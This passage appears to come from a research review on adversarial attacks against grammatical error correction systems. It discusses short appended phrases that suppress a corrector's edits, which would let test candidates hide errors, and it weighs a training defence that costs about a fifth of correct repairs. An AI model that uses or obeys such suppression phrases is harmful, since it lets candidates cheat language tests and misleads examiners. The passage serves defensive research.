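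None of these studies tested a defence against the short phrases that Raina and colleagues used to suppress corrections. CPR training looks suited to the problem, because adding a phrase after a sentence changes its context, and the penalty would push the corrector to treat the candidate's own words as it did without the phrase. But the method also leads the corrector to make a fifth fewer correct repairs, so a language test that counts edits would miss more of every candidate's errors, even when nobody is cheating.
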